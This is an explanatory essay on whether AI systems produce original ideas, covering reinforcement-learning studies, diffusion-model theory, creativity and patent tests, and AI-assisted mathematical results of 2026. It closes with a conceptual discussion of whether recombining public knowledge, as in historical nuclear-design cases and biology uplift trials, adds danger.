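With p = 2%, this is 2% for one try and 92% for 128 tries.

Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average chance of solving a problem in one try (pass@1) has risen from 16% to 45%, but its average chance of solving one within 128 tries (pass@128) has fallen from 96% to 50%. Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one set of problems, a trained model with 32 billion weights did better than its base model on the first try but about nine percentage points worse within 128 tries.

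With many tries, a model can also reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the starting model's rare successes. For 24 of the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, at least one attempt contained a valid solution. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, widened that range. These results concern open models from 2025, and Yue and colleagues thought longer training and more interaction with an environment might change them.

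Yuan, Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion the same year in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They first taught a model some functions separately, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to apply one function to the result of another. The model then solved combinations that were not in this training, including some of more than two functions. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not produce this ability. The ability also transferred to a different task for which the model had learned only the single steps.

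Both results can be right. Yue and colleagues mostly used standard problems that the starting model could already solve occasionally, so there was little room for new solutions. Yuan and colleagues used combinations that were much less familiar to the model, but it already knew every function in them. Their result suggests that reinforcement learning can teach new combinations of known skills, but leaves open whether it can teach a completely new elementary skill.

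### Creating an ability or revealing one

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* how training a model on single steps can change its success on problems that take several. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. If the errors are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If training makes each step a little over twice as reliable, at 70%, the probability of solving the whole problem rises about 70-fold, to 0.7⁵, or 17%.

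The researchers tested this on invented versions of four mathematical systems. In one, based on the Enigma cipher machine, letters stand for the numbers 0 to 25 and the model adds them position by position, wrapping around to 0 after 25, so ACZ plus BBC is BDB. The researchers trained models with reinforcement learning on problems with one operation, then tested them on problems with two to five. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, it solved 22.6% at least once in eight attempts afterwards, with an average success rate of about 60% on those it solved. Accuracy on whole problems closely followed the product of the accuracies on their steps. Training also made some skills worse, particularly in the Llama and Gemma models.

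Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if the model's chance of solving it is below about 2.3%, and as within its abilities if the chance is at least 12.5%. The lower threshold comes from the fact that a model that fails all of 128 tries probably has a true success rate below 3/128. The upper threshold corresponds to an average of one success in eight tries. The model in the five-step example went from a success rate of 0.24% to 17%, so it gained an ability by these thresholds.

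Other thresholds give different answers. If 0.1% is enough, the model had the ability all along and training only made it easier to see. If it takes 50%, the model does not have the ability even after training. The same two models also look very different depending on how many tries they get:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success, steps at 30% | Chance of at least one success, steps at 70% |
|---|---|---|
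| 1 | 0.24% | 17% |
| 8 | 1.9% | 77% |
| 128 | 27% | over 99.9% |
| 1,024 | 92% | over 99.9% |

The concept of ability would be useless if it covered everything a model has any chance above zero of doing. Yue and colleagues point out that a program that picked tokens at random would eventually write a correct solution, though no computer could run it for long enough.

The sensible threshold depends on what someone wants to do with the model. A programmer whose tests can recognise a correct program can use a model that succeeds 0.24% of the time, because it will need about 410 tries on average. A traveller who asks for one route and cannot check it gets little from a model that is right 17% of the time. Training therefore reduced the number of tries the programmer needs to use an ability the model already had, but left the model unreliable for the traveller. In both cases, training raised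 the probability of each step, which raised the probability of a full solution.

### Which combinations a model can learn

A model that performs single steps more reliably will not necessarily find the right sequence of them. A program that checks only the final answer does not identify which steps helped, and a wrong method can give the right answer. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, worked out when this feedback is enough to learn the right sequence. In their simplified model, the system already has a fixed set of elementary skills and only has to learn which one to use at each step.

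For each skill and step, they define the task-advantage ratio:

ρ = P(correct answer | the system uses the skill at this step) / P(correct answer | it does not).

Training makes the system more likely to use the skill at that step if the ratio is above one, and less likely if it is below one. Suppose the system gets the right answer 40% of the time after the correct first step and 10% of the time otherwise. The ratio is 4, so training favours the correct step. But if the system is poor at the later steps, it might succeed only 5% of the time after the correct first step, compared with 10% for a crude shortcut. The ratio is then 0.5, so training favours the shortcut.

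The ratio can also be exactly one. Suppose the task is to say whether the sum of ten numbers is odd or even, and the system guesses at random whether the last number is odd or even. Its final answer is then right half the time whether or not it handled the first number correctly, so training does not favor the correct first step.

Barzilai and colleagues proved that when each correct step gives a clear advantage, the number of training rounds needed grows only with the square of the number of steps. Without such an advantage, learning can take exponentially long or settle on a wrong sequence. Two models with the same elementary skills can therefore gain different abilities from the same training, because their chances of completing the later steps differ. The proof assumes that training leaves the elementary skills unchanged, so it cannot show whether a system could acquire new elementary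 skills.

### New images from old patches

Nobody can trace exactly how most language models combine what they learned to produce an output. Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli came close to doing this for some image generators in *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models* (2024). A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in small steps until an image appears. It learns to do this from training images with added noise.

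A diffusion model that learned this task perfectly on its training images would only reproduce those images. Kamb and Ganguli traced the new images to two limits on convolutional networks, a common type of image network. Such a network uses only a small area around each pixel to adjust it, and it applies the same rule everywhere in the image. It therefore cannot determine which whole training image to reproduce, or where in that image an area belongs. The network makes each area more like the training patches it already resembles, and different areas can come to resemble parts of different training images.

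In a finished image, each pixel matches the centre of the training patch most similar to the area around it. Suppose there are only two training images, one all black and one all white, and the network bases each pixel on the three-by-three area around it. Every training patch is then all black or all white, so each pixel must have the majority colour of its area. An image with a black left half and a white right half meets this condition. In the black column at the boundary, each area has six black pixels and three white ones, and in the white column next to it the numbers are reversed. An image with broad vertical stripes also meets the condition. Neither image was in the training set, and the number of images that meet the condition grows exponentially with image size.

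Kamb and Ganguli turned this account into formulas that predict a whole image from the training images and the starting noise, without training a network. They also trained convolutional networks on images of handwritten digits and clothing, and on small photographs. For a typical image, the formulas accounted for about 90% or more of the variation in the network's pixel values. In these cases, the output is almost literally a recombination, and it is also an image that nobody had made before.

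The same account explains why image generators sometimes draw people with too many fingers or limbs. Each area can look like part of a normal hand or arm, but a network that sees only small areas cannot count the fingers or limbs it has already drawn. The formulas were less accurate for networks with attention, which connects distant parts of an image. Language models also rely on attention, so the theory does not carry over directly to text.

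## Original ideas and discoveries

A network that builds a striped image from existing patches has made something new, but few people would call it a discovery. People who doubt that AI systems are original usually mean that the systems don't have new ideas the way scientists and artists do. In 2026, AI systems settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Sceptics can no longer point to a lack of results, so the dispute is now about what counts as an idea and whether people can have kinds of ideas that models can't.

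### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Boden distinguished ideas new to one person from ideas new to history. She also classified creative ideas by how people arrive at them. Combinational creativity means joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity means finding something nobody had noticed within a conceptual space, which is an established style or theory with its own rules. Transformational creativity means changing one of those rules, so that people can have ideas the old style or theory did not allow.

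Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome is clearly a combination, since both halves had already been published. Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection is a disputed case. Darwin combined Thomas Malthus's argument that populations outgrow their food supply with what breeders knew about variation and inheritance. But the theory also let biologists explain the apparent design of living things without a designer, which looks more like a change in the rules of biology.

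A student who writes a fugue by the usual rules is exploring. A move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is harder to classify. AlphaGo played it as move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and calculated that a human expert would choose it about once in 10,000 times. The move obeyed the rules of Go, so in one sense AlphaGo was exploring. But the move went against a convention about where to place stones early in a game, and professionals later rethought that convention.

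Non-Euclidean geometry is a clear transformation. In the 1820s, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky each worked out a geometry in which many lines through the same point can be parallel to a given line, whereas Euclid's axioms allow only one. Boden's favourite example, the benzene ring, is easier to dispute. Chemists had described carbon compounds as open chains, and in 1865 August Kekulé proposed that benzene's six carbon atoms form a ring. Kekulé changed the rules of the conceptual space if it contained only chains, but if it contained every arrangement that gives each atom the right number of bonds, it already included rings and he was the first to explore them.

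In 2006, the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins formally described changing the rules of a conceptual space as a search through a larger space, in which each point is a set of rules. Whether an idea explores a space or transforms it therefore depends on which space one describes, and so does whether it counts as what Ord calls hyperpolation.

### Two tests from patent law

Patent offices decide whether inventions are new without relying on a theory of creativity. In both American and European law, an invention must pass two separate tests.

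A patent application defines an invention as a list of parts and how they fit together. The invention fails the novelty test only if a single earlier source discloses all of it. For example, a wheeled chair with a built-in lamp passes if one catalogue shows a wheeled chair and another shows a chair with a lamp, because neither catalogue shows both features in one chair.

The obviousness test lets patent examiners combine sources. They ask whether the invention would have been obvious, when the inventor applied, to a person of ordinary skill who knew everything already published in the field. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor was obvious, because adjustable pedals and sensors both existed, carmakers had a reason to join them, and the result was predictable. In *United States v. Adams* (1966), the Court upheld a patent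 on a battery that started working when someone added water. Its materials were also known, but earlier work suggested that such a battery would fail, and experts at first did not believe that it worked.

The five-hour figure for the train journey passes the novelty test if no timetable gives it, but it fails the obviousness test, because anyone who had both documents would add the two times. Swanson's hypothesis was not an obvious choice from the two literatures, since a mechanical search ranked more than a thousand other suggestions above it. Courts also treat other people's failure to solve a problem as evidence that the solution was not obvious. Theorems can't be patented, but the same reasoning applies to a famous open problem, which people have long tried and failed to solve.

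### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil later deleted the post. On Bloom's website, "open" meant only that he did not know of a paper that solved the problem. GPT-5 had found such papers by searching the literature. The solution to problem 339, for example, had been in print since 2003.

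The claim failed the novelty test because an earlier source already contained the solution to each of the ten problems. The solutions were new only to Bloom's website, but readers of the announcement took them to be new to mathematics. The search was still useful, because old papers often state a problem in different terms, and the person who kept the list had missed these.

This case was easy to resolve because GPT-5 cited the papers it had found. If a model had reproduced one of the proofs from memory, without a reference, the output would have looked exactly like a discovery. The website's listing of the problem as open would not have shown that the proof was new, so someone would have had to search for earlier solutions, as Gupta and Pruthi's experts did for research proposals. Even a thorough search of published work can miss a source that exists only in private. Howlett's *OpenAI claims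 blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that before OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, rumours about the proof's origins circulated among mathematicians. OpenAI denied all the allegations.

A later Erdős problem shows why the obviousness test is also needed. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved problem 281, which had no known published solution. A reader of Bloom's website then noticed that the answer follows from two old theorems. One, by C. A. Rogers, identifies the worst case, and the other, published by Harold Davenport and Erdős in 1936, settles that case. No single source contained the solution, so the proof passes the novelty test. A specialist who saw the two theorems together might call the answer obvious, but Erdős had co-written one of them and still listed the problem as open.

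### What was new in the mathematics of 2026

*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) counts about three famous open problems solved each year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. The results differ in what they added to mathematics.

In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture of 1939 with a new construction. The conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has the table of derivatives

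| | derivative in x | derivative in y |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 |
| y + x² | 2x | 1 |

The determinant of this table is 1 × 1 − 0 × 2x = 1 at every point, and another polynomial map, (x, y − x²), reverses the first. The conjecture was that every polynomial map with a nonzero constant determinant can be reversed by another polynomial map. Alpöge and Fable 5 found a map of three-dimensional space that has a nonzero constant determinant but can't be reversed. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* notes that the announcement was 216 characters long. Like Cole's factors, the map is much easier to check than to find. Most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true, so the model did not get the answer by repeating the prevailing opinion in its training text.

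In August, Claude wrote a paper about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed (Claude, 2026). Its key words include three established tools: the explicit formula, which relates the zeros to the primes; pair correlation, which describes how the zeros are spaced; and Sylvester's law of inertia, a nineteenth-century theorem of linear algebra. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". If Maynard is right, combining known tools, as this paper appears to do, can itself be a new idea, just as the Supreme Court found in the Adams case that combining known materials was an invention.

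The Riemann hypothesis itself fell in November. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about primes. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and Li(x) is a standard smooth estimate of it, then for some constant C and all x from 2 upwards

|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C√x log x.

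On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, written as 17 million lines in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the organisations responsible for Lean confirmed the proof the next day, and compares the event to AlphaGo's 37th move.

Alpöge's statement, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length, describes the proof as a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov had worked on a related problem in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. In its simplest form, the argument counts N points by building a polynomial that is zero at all of them. If the polynomial has degree D and its first m − 1 derivatives are also zero at each point, each point uses up m of the polynomial's D possible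 zeros, so

N ≤ D/m.

With D = 1,000 and m = 10, there can be at most 100 points. A larger m gives a tighter bound. The method does not carry over directly to ordinary primes, because whole numbers cannot be differentiated.

Alpöge and Claude had found new ideas in a simpler setting, and these led them to try theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain would take the place of one derivative. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, so a sum up to one million would need about a thousand. Alpöge thought this suggestion would astonish other mathematicians.

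By this account, the proof combines a known strategy and known tools with new ideas from both Alpöge and Claude. Alpöge's timeline starts with a predecessor, a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) says it is unclear how much of Alpöge's success comes from skill in using AI and how much from access to better models.

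The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. As far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics, according to Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. It may well contain new connections, as Pagel expects, but nobody yet knows where they are. The proof would fill about 60,000 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Soon after the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", quoted in McBurnett (2026), *After the heroes*.

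In December, OpenAI released a Lean proof, by an internal model, that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false, along with six papers on the subject. The old tools are easier to separate from the new construction in this case. Two spaces have the same topology if a reversible map between them is continuous in both directions. They are smoothly equivalent if some such map is also smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with y = x³, which is smooth, although its inverse is not smooth at zero, where it has a vertical tangent. The conjecture was that any smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. The Lean proof establishes one counterexample, called an "exotic" sphere. GeekRadar cites a public build report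 in which Lean's checker accepted the proof with no steps left out. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, but the Lean proof does not cover that argument, and specialists have only begun to examine it.

By 2010, topologists had known possible counterexamples to the smooth 4-dimensional Poincaré conjecture for more than 30 years. They lacked an invariant (a quantity that must be the same for smoothly equivalent spaces) that could distinguish these examples from the ordinary sphere. In *Man and machine thinking about the smooth 4-dimensional Poincaré conjecture* (2010), Freedman, Gompf and colleagues investigated one from Khovanov homology, a theory that began with knots. In *Khovanov homology and exotic 4-manifolds*, Qiuyu Ren and Michael Willis later used a related tool, the skein lasagna module, to distinguish other pairs of four-dimensional spaces.

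OpenAI's lead paper applies the same tool to a new construction. *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes surfaces built from pairs of parallel doughnut shapes with opposite orientations. OpenAI's paper argues that these surfaces are independent of one another in the skein lasagna module, and that this distinguishes the exotic spheres from the ordinary one. The Lean proof takes another route, which GeekRadar describes as counting nonabelian monopoles, solutions to certain equations from physics. In Boden's terms, all this looks like exploration, because the model used topologists' existing theories to answer a question they had already asked.

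### Where the ECDSA seeds came from

One discovery of 2026 concerned the history of the mathematical curves used in ECDSA, a common method for digital signatures. The US National Security Agency supplied the "seed" numbers behind several of these curves for a standard adopted in 2000, without explaining where it got them. A scrambling function turns each seed into part of a curve's definition. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a secret weakness.

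People searching for the origin of the NIST elliptic curve seeds had followed an agency employee's recollection that they came from a joke phrase. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model had found the origin in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from the clock, which makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

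The result is convincing because it is very unlikely to be luck. Each seed is 160 bits long, so a wrong procedure would match a given seed about once in 10^48 tries. Even after a billion tries, the chance of an accidental match would be about one in 10^39. The generator and starting values were ordinary, but the model had to look beyond the explanation people remembered to find the right combination. Nobody had published that combination, though whoever ran the generator in the 1990s presumably once knew it.

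### Results and concepts

Sceptics can accept all these results and still deny that models have new ideas, on the grounds that originality in mathematics lies in concepts rather than theorems. The mathematician David Bessis gives the best-known recent version of this argument, although his main concern is how mathematicians assign credit. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes an unpublished paper that he considers his most innovative. Its main theorem took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. Bessis later used one of these definitions to solve a classical problem, which made his reputation, but he thinks the credit should have gone to the definitions.

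Najib Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, shares this preference for concepts and explanations. Idrissi uses language models a lot in research, and has seen little evidence that they can build a theory over a long period or decide which results should organise a paper. But Idrissi also says that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable even if the proof explains little. For example, mathematicians had proved hundreds of theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", and all of them now hold without the "if".

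Another reply is that results and ideas are hard to separate. Claude's suggestion of a chain of √X theta lifts was a guess about what would work, not a theorem or a definition. It resembled Bessis's sense that a certain theorem should exist. When Maynard praised the August paper, he too was judging the idea in it.

Bessis's own example also shows that a new concept need not come from new material. He laid the groundwork for his theory by replacing the axioms in about a dozen classical papers with slightly more general ones, which he calls "a giant conceptual find-and-replace". Anyone who counts this as original cannot reject a model's output just because it modifies existing papers. Bessis would answer that the creative part was knowing which axioms to change and why. That is reasonable, but it means judging an idea by the choice behind it and what it makes possible, and one can judge a model's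 output the same way.

It is too early to know whether the 2026 proofs contain concepts of this kind. Other mathematicians show a concept's worth by using it, which takes time. Bessis's definitions appeared in a preprint in 2006 and later in a 700-page book. By early December 2026, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had been public for only two weeks, and nobody had read all of it. There may also be early signs of theory-building in physics. Pagel reports that on 25 November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a candidate quantum theory of gravity after months of work with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

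### Does the standard move?

The common complaint that sceptics change the standard whenever a machine meets it is unfair to those who already valued concepts. Idrissi points to a 1994 essay by the mathematician William Thurston, who asked how mathematicians advance human understanding rather than how they prove theorems. The complaint is more justified against the profession as a whole. Bessis describes an unwritten code under which mathematicians get no credit for definitions and the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. If mathematicians who lived by that code now say that theorems were never the point, they have changed their standard. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao openly recommended a change, arguing that mathematicians should care less about who proves something first and more about giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

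In *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026), the mathematician Qi Guo suggests that anyone who judges a paper as a human contribution should subtract every part that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did that part by hand. What is left is the person's contribution, such as choosing the problem, reformulating it or creating a concept. This standard changes as AI tools improve.

Suppose 60% of a 2020 paper's merit comes from a difficult proof and 40% from a new definition. If standard tools can reproduce the proof by 2026, the paper's merit falls to 40% of its original level. If they can also reproduce the definition by 2030, it falls to zero, even though the paper hasn't changed. Patent law avoids this problem by judging obviousness as of a fixed date, so an invention that was not obvious when the inventor applied does not become obvious because of later advances in the field.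 Guo's rule could do the same by comparing each paper with the tools available in the year it was published.

The rule makes sense for hiring, since a committee needs to know what a candidate can add to tools that everyone has. But it cannot show that models lack originality, because it gives no credit for anything standard tools can reproduce, and that includes everything a standard model produces. Even a theory that would have made a person famous would score zero once a public model could come up with it.

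Some of the skills on Guo's list are also less exclusively human than they look. Guo compares AI tools to a high-speed train, which takes people a long way but does not choose the destination. Claude's August paper is a partial exception, because a person still chose the general direction. Anthropic explains that Claude had been asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It could not do that at the time, but it found something else worth proving and volunteered to write it up.

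### People recombine too

A popular reply to sceptics is that people also only recombine what they have taken in. Turing's reply to Lovelace made a similar point. The argument has two premises:

1. People build every new idea out of material they already have, such as words, lessons and experiences.
2. People sometimes have genuinely original ideas.

It follows that an idea can be original even if its author built it entirely from existing material. The first premise is plausible, since Kekulé already had atoms, bonds and rings, and Bessis had a dozen papers. In the KSR decision, the Supreme Court said that nearly all claimed discoveries must be "combinations of what, in some sense, is already known". The argument refutes the claim that a model cannot be original just because it learned everything from its training corpus.

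People also build ideas from existing material, but this does not show that any model is original. A program that prints random words from a dictionary builds its output from existing material too. It also does not show that people and models recombine material in the same way or equally well. People learn from sight, touch and experiments as well as from text, and may notice that the world does not match what they have read. Models that run experiments can do some of this too, but much of their knowledge still comes from human writing.

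Saying that models "recombine" existing material is a criticism only if the word doesn't apply to all writing. Every English novel combines a few dozen letters and punctuation marks, and people don't think less of novels for it. To support the criticism, a sceptic has to name a process that only people use or a test that only people pass.

Several obvious tests of originality no longer separate language models from people. Models can produce content that is absent from the published record, solve problems that specialists had failed to solve for generations, and overturn what experts believed, as Fable 5 did with the Jacobian conjecture. Most people could do none of these things in mathematics. Models still fail some simple visual questions that most people answer easily, but those questions test perception rather than originality.

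Creating a concept that a whole field adopts is the best test sceptics have left. Some people have clearly passed it, and there is no equally clear case of a model doing so without a person's help. But very few people pass it. If everyone who fails is only recombining, that includes nearly everyone, even most working mathematicians. The test can support the claim that the best human thinkers have done something models have not yet done, which is much weaker than the claim that people create and models do not.

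Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an experiment that would not require waiting years for a field to judge the result. Developers would train a model only on text from before 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be strong evidence of transformational creativity if no later text had slipped into the training data. Failure would be harder to interpret, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 would also have failed.

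## Whether recombined public knowledge adds danger

An output can be dangerous without being a discovery. Some people nevertheless find it reassuring that language models learn from published material, and reason as follows:

1. When a language model writes about a hazard, it can only recombine public sources.
2. Presenting public knowledge again adds no danger.

They conclude that a model's knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks is not a safety concern.

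The argument is valid, but it defines novelty relative to the published record. The danger of an output depends on what it allows a particular person to do, so what that person already knows is a more relevant reference point. The five-hour train journey was new to the traveller even though the station clerk already knew about it. Two cases from before the age of AI show how much work it can take to reach a conclusion that public facts already support.

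### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two young physicists to design a nuclear weapon without secret information. A third joined them in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. All three had recent doctorates and no experience with weapons. The laboratory wanted to know how hard the task would be for the next country that tried it, the "Nth country". The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington, has published the declassified records.

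The physicists could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers. They could communicate with the committee that supervised them only in writing, because a facial expression might have revealed whether an idea was right. The laboratory expected the work to take a year. They completed their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, later told them that their weapon would have been roughly as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

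Anyone who received the finished design would have saved those three person-years and the trouble of finding the right people, even though every source behind it was public. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded, since these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. But three person-years is not the minimum. The physicists chose the harder of two possible designs, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and thought they could have finished the other much sooner.

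The US government still withholds the list of open publications that the physicists consulted. Anyone may read the publications, but the list would show which few books and articles in a large library are worth reading. Officials evidently think this selection would help a weapons programme, though they may be too cautious.

The experiment also supports a more modest reassurance, because the physicists produced only a design. Its report estimated that a plant to make the bomb material would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. The National Security Archive considers access to this material still the main barrier to building a weapon. Three person-years of design work is a small part of such a programme, so avoiding that work matters most to a country that has already solved the other problems.

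### Howard Morland's article

In 1978, *The Progressive*, an American political magazine, commissioned the journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and interviewing employees, and pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. In March 1979, the government asked a federal court to stop the magazine from publishing it.

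The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same information. The government accepted that some of it was public, but argued that the danger came from concepts that nobody had disclosed together. Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, sided with the government and blocked publication. He wrote that even where the facts were public, the author had needed skill to tell relevant from irrelevant information and to ask the right questions. He did not think the article would let anyone build a bomb in a basement, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". As an example of a blind alley, he described how a French team in the late 1930s left an elementary point out of its equations for a nuclear chain reaction, and no other physicist noticed for about a year.

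The ruling is only partly about recombination, because Judge Warren also found that the article contained concepts that were not public. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on nuclear weapons, supported this in a sworn statement. Warren decided from written statements, without hearing the experts cross-examined. According to *United States v. The Progressive*, an encyclopedia entry on the case, the government dropped its suit before a final judgment, after newspapers published similar information, and Morland's article appeared in November 1979.

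Other people's attempts are a better guide to how hard the task was. A professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had challenged his graduate students for years to produce a workable design, and none had succeeded. But one of the published documents was a letter from Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer and nuclear weapons hobbyist who had worked out a design from public sources, though it was less accurate than Morland's. An amateur could do much of the work, but most people who tried either failed or made mistakes.

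By going to court to suppress Morland's article, the government implied that his design was largely correct, which his sources had not revealed. A group of scientists at another government laboratory complained about this to a senator. Some public accounts of a difficult subject are wrong, so a reader benefits from learning which one is right. The Livermore physicists had a similar advantage because they knew that an atomic bomb was possible, while the scientists who built the first one had not been sure.

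### Can harmless facts add up to a harmful one?

People who decide what governments keep secret have argued for decades about whether recombining public knowledge adds danger. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter of a guide to American secrecy rules, defends the view that a mere collection of unclassified facts should stay unclassified. One of its arguments is that releasing an unclassified fact does no damage, so releasing many of them does none either, just as adding zeros gives zero.

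But damage does not always add up this way. Suppose a door has a four-digit code and locks permanently after three wrong tries. A burglar who knows nothing has a 0.03% chance of getting in. Knowing either half raises the chance to 3%, and knowing both raises it to 100%. Almost all the danger comes from having the two halves together.

The chapter says officials should then have kept one of the halves secret. It tells them to assume that every reader is an expert who knows everything already published on the subject. Such a reader is close to the ideal reader of information theory. The assumption makes sense when deciding what to release to a rival government with many experts, but it cannot show how much a collection would help a non-expert.

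The chapter also excludes from its rule collections that require expert judgement. A clerk can copy all the distances between a state's cities from public maps, but a technical handbook requires an expert to judge which data are reliable. The chapter treats that judgement as new information, which officials may classify. A language model also selects and combines material when it answers a question, so if it selects well, its answer is more like the handbook than the clerk's table.

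### The case for measuring marginal risk

Neither historical case shows that a chatbot makes anyone more dangerous, because search engines, textbooks and online videos already make it much easier to find and combine facts. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, argues that the danger of openly released models should be judged by marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing technology. Anyone who warns of a danger should therefore describe the threat, estimate how large it is without the model, account for existing defences, and show what the model adds. Kapoor and colleagues found that the research available at the time mostly had not done this.

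This position is stronger than the reassuring argument because it requires a comparison with existing sources rather than assuming that public knowledge is harmless. Without that comparison, both a model that explains how viruses spread and a public library would look dangerous. Restrictions also hinder vaccine researchers and network defenders, who ask many of the same questions as attackers. If a refusal withholds only what a web search would supply, it hinders these users without preventing harm.

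A complete comparison has to include how many people try to cause harm as well as how often they succeed. If N₀ people would try without the model, each with probability p₀ of success, and N₁ would try with it, each with probability p₁, the expected number of additional successes is

N₁p₁ − N₀p₀.

Suppose that without the model, 100 people would attempt a harmful task, each with a 0.1% chance of success, for an expected 0.1 successes. If the model doubles everyone's chances, the expected number rises to 0.2. If it also doubles the number of people who try, by making the task look more feasible, the expected number rises to 0.4. Experiments can measure changes in the success rate, usually on a harmless substitute task, but they provide little evidence about how many people would try.

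### Human trials in biology

Researchers have measured counterfactual uplift mostly in biology, by giving some people a model and others only the internet. The largest early trial was OpenAI's in 2024. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several others, including one that the research organisation RAND ran with teams of participants. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) report the two largest trials since then.

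| Trial | Participants | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | written answers | small gains, not statistically significant |
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | written plans | no significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | mixed questions | no significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | laboratory | no evidence of uplift |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 people | laboratory | model group ahead, but too few people to tell |
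| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | computer-based tasks | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | laboratory | no significant uplift |

In OpenAI's trial, half the participants had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Graders marked the accuracy of the answers out of ten. With the model, the average score was 0.88 points higher for the biologists and 0.25 higher for the students, differences that could easily have been due to chance. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so the result is mainly of historical interest. In 2025, Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 found that people who used it did 2.53 times as well as those who did not.

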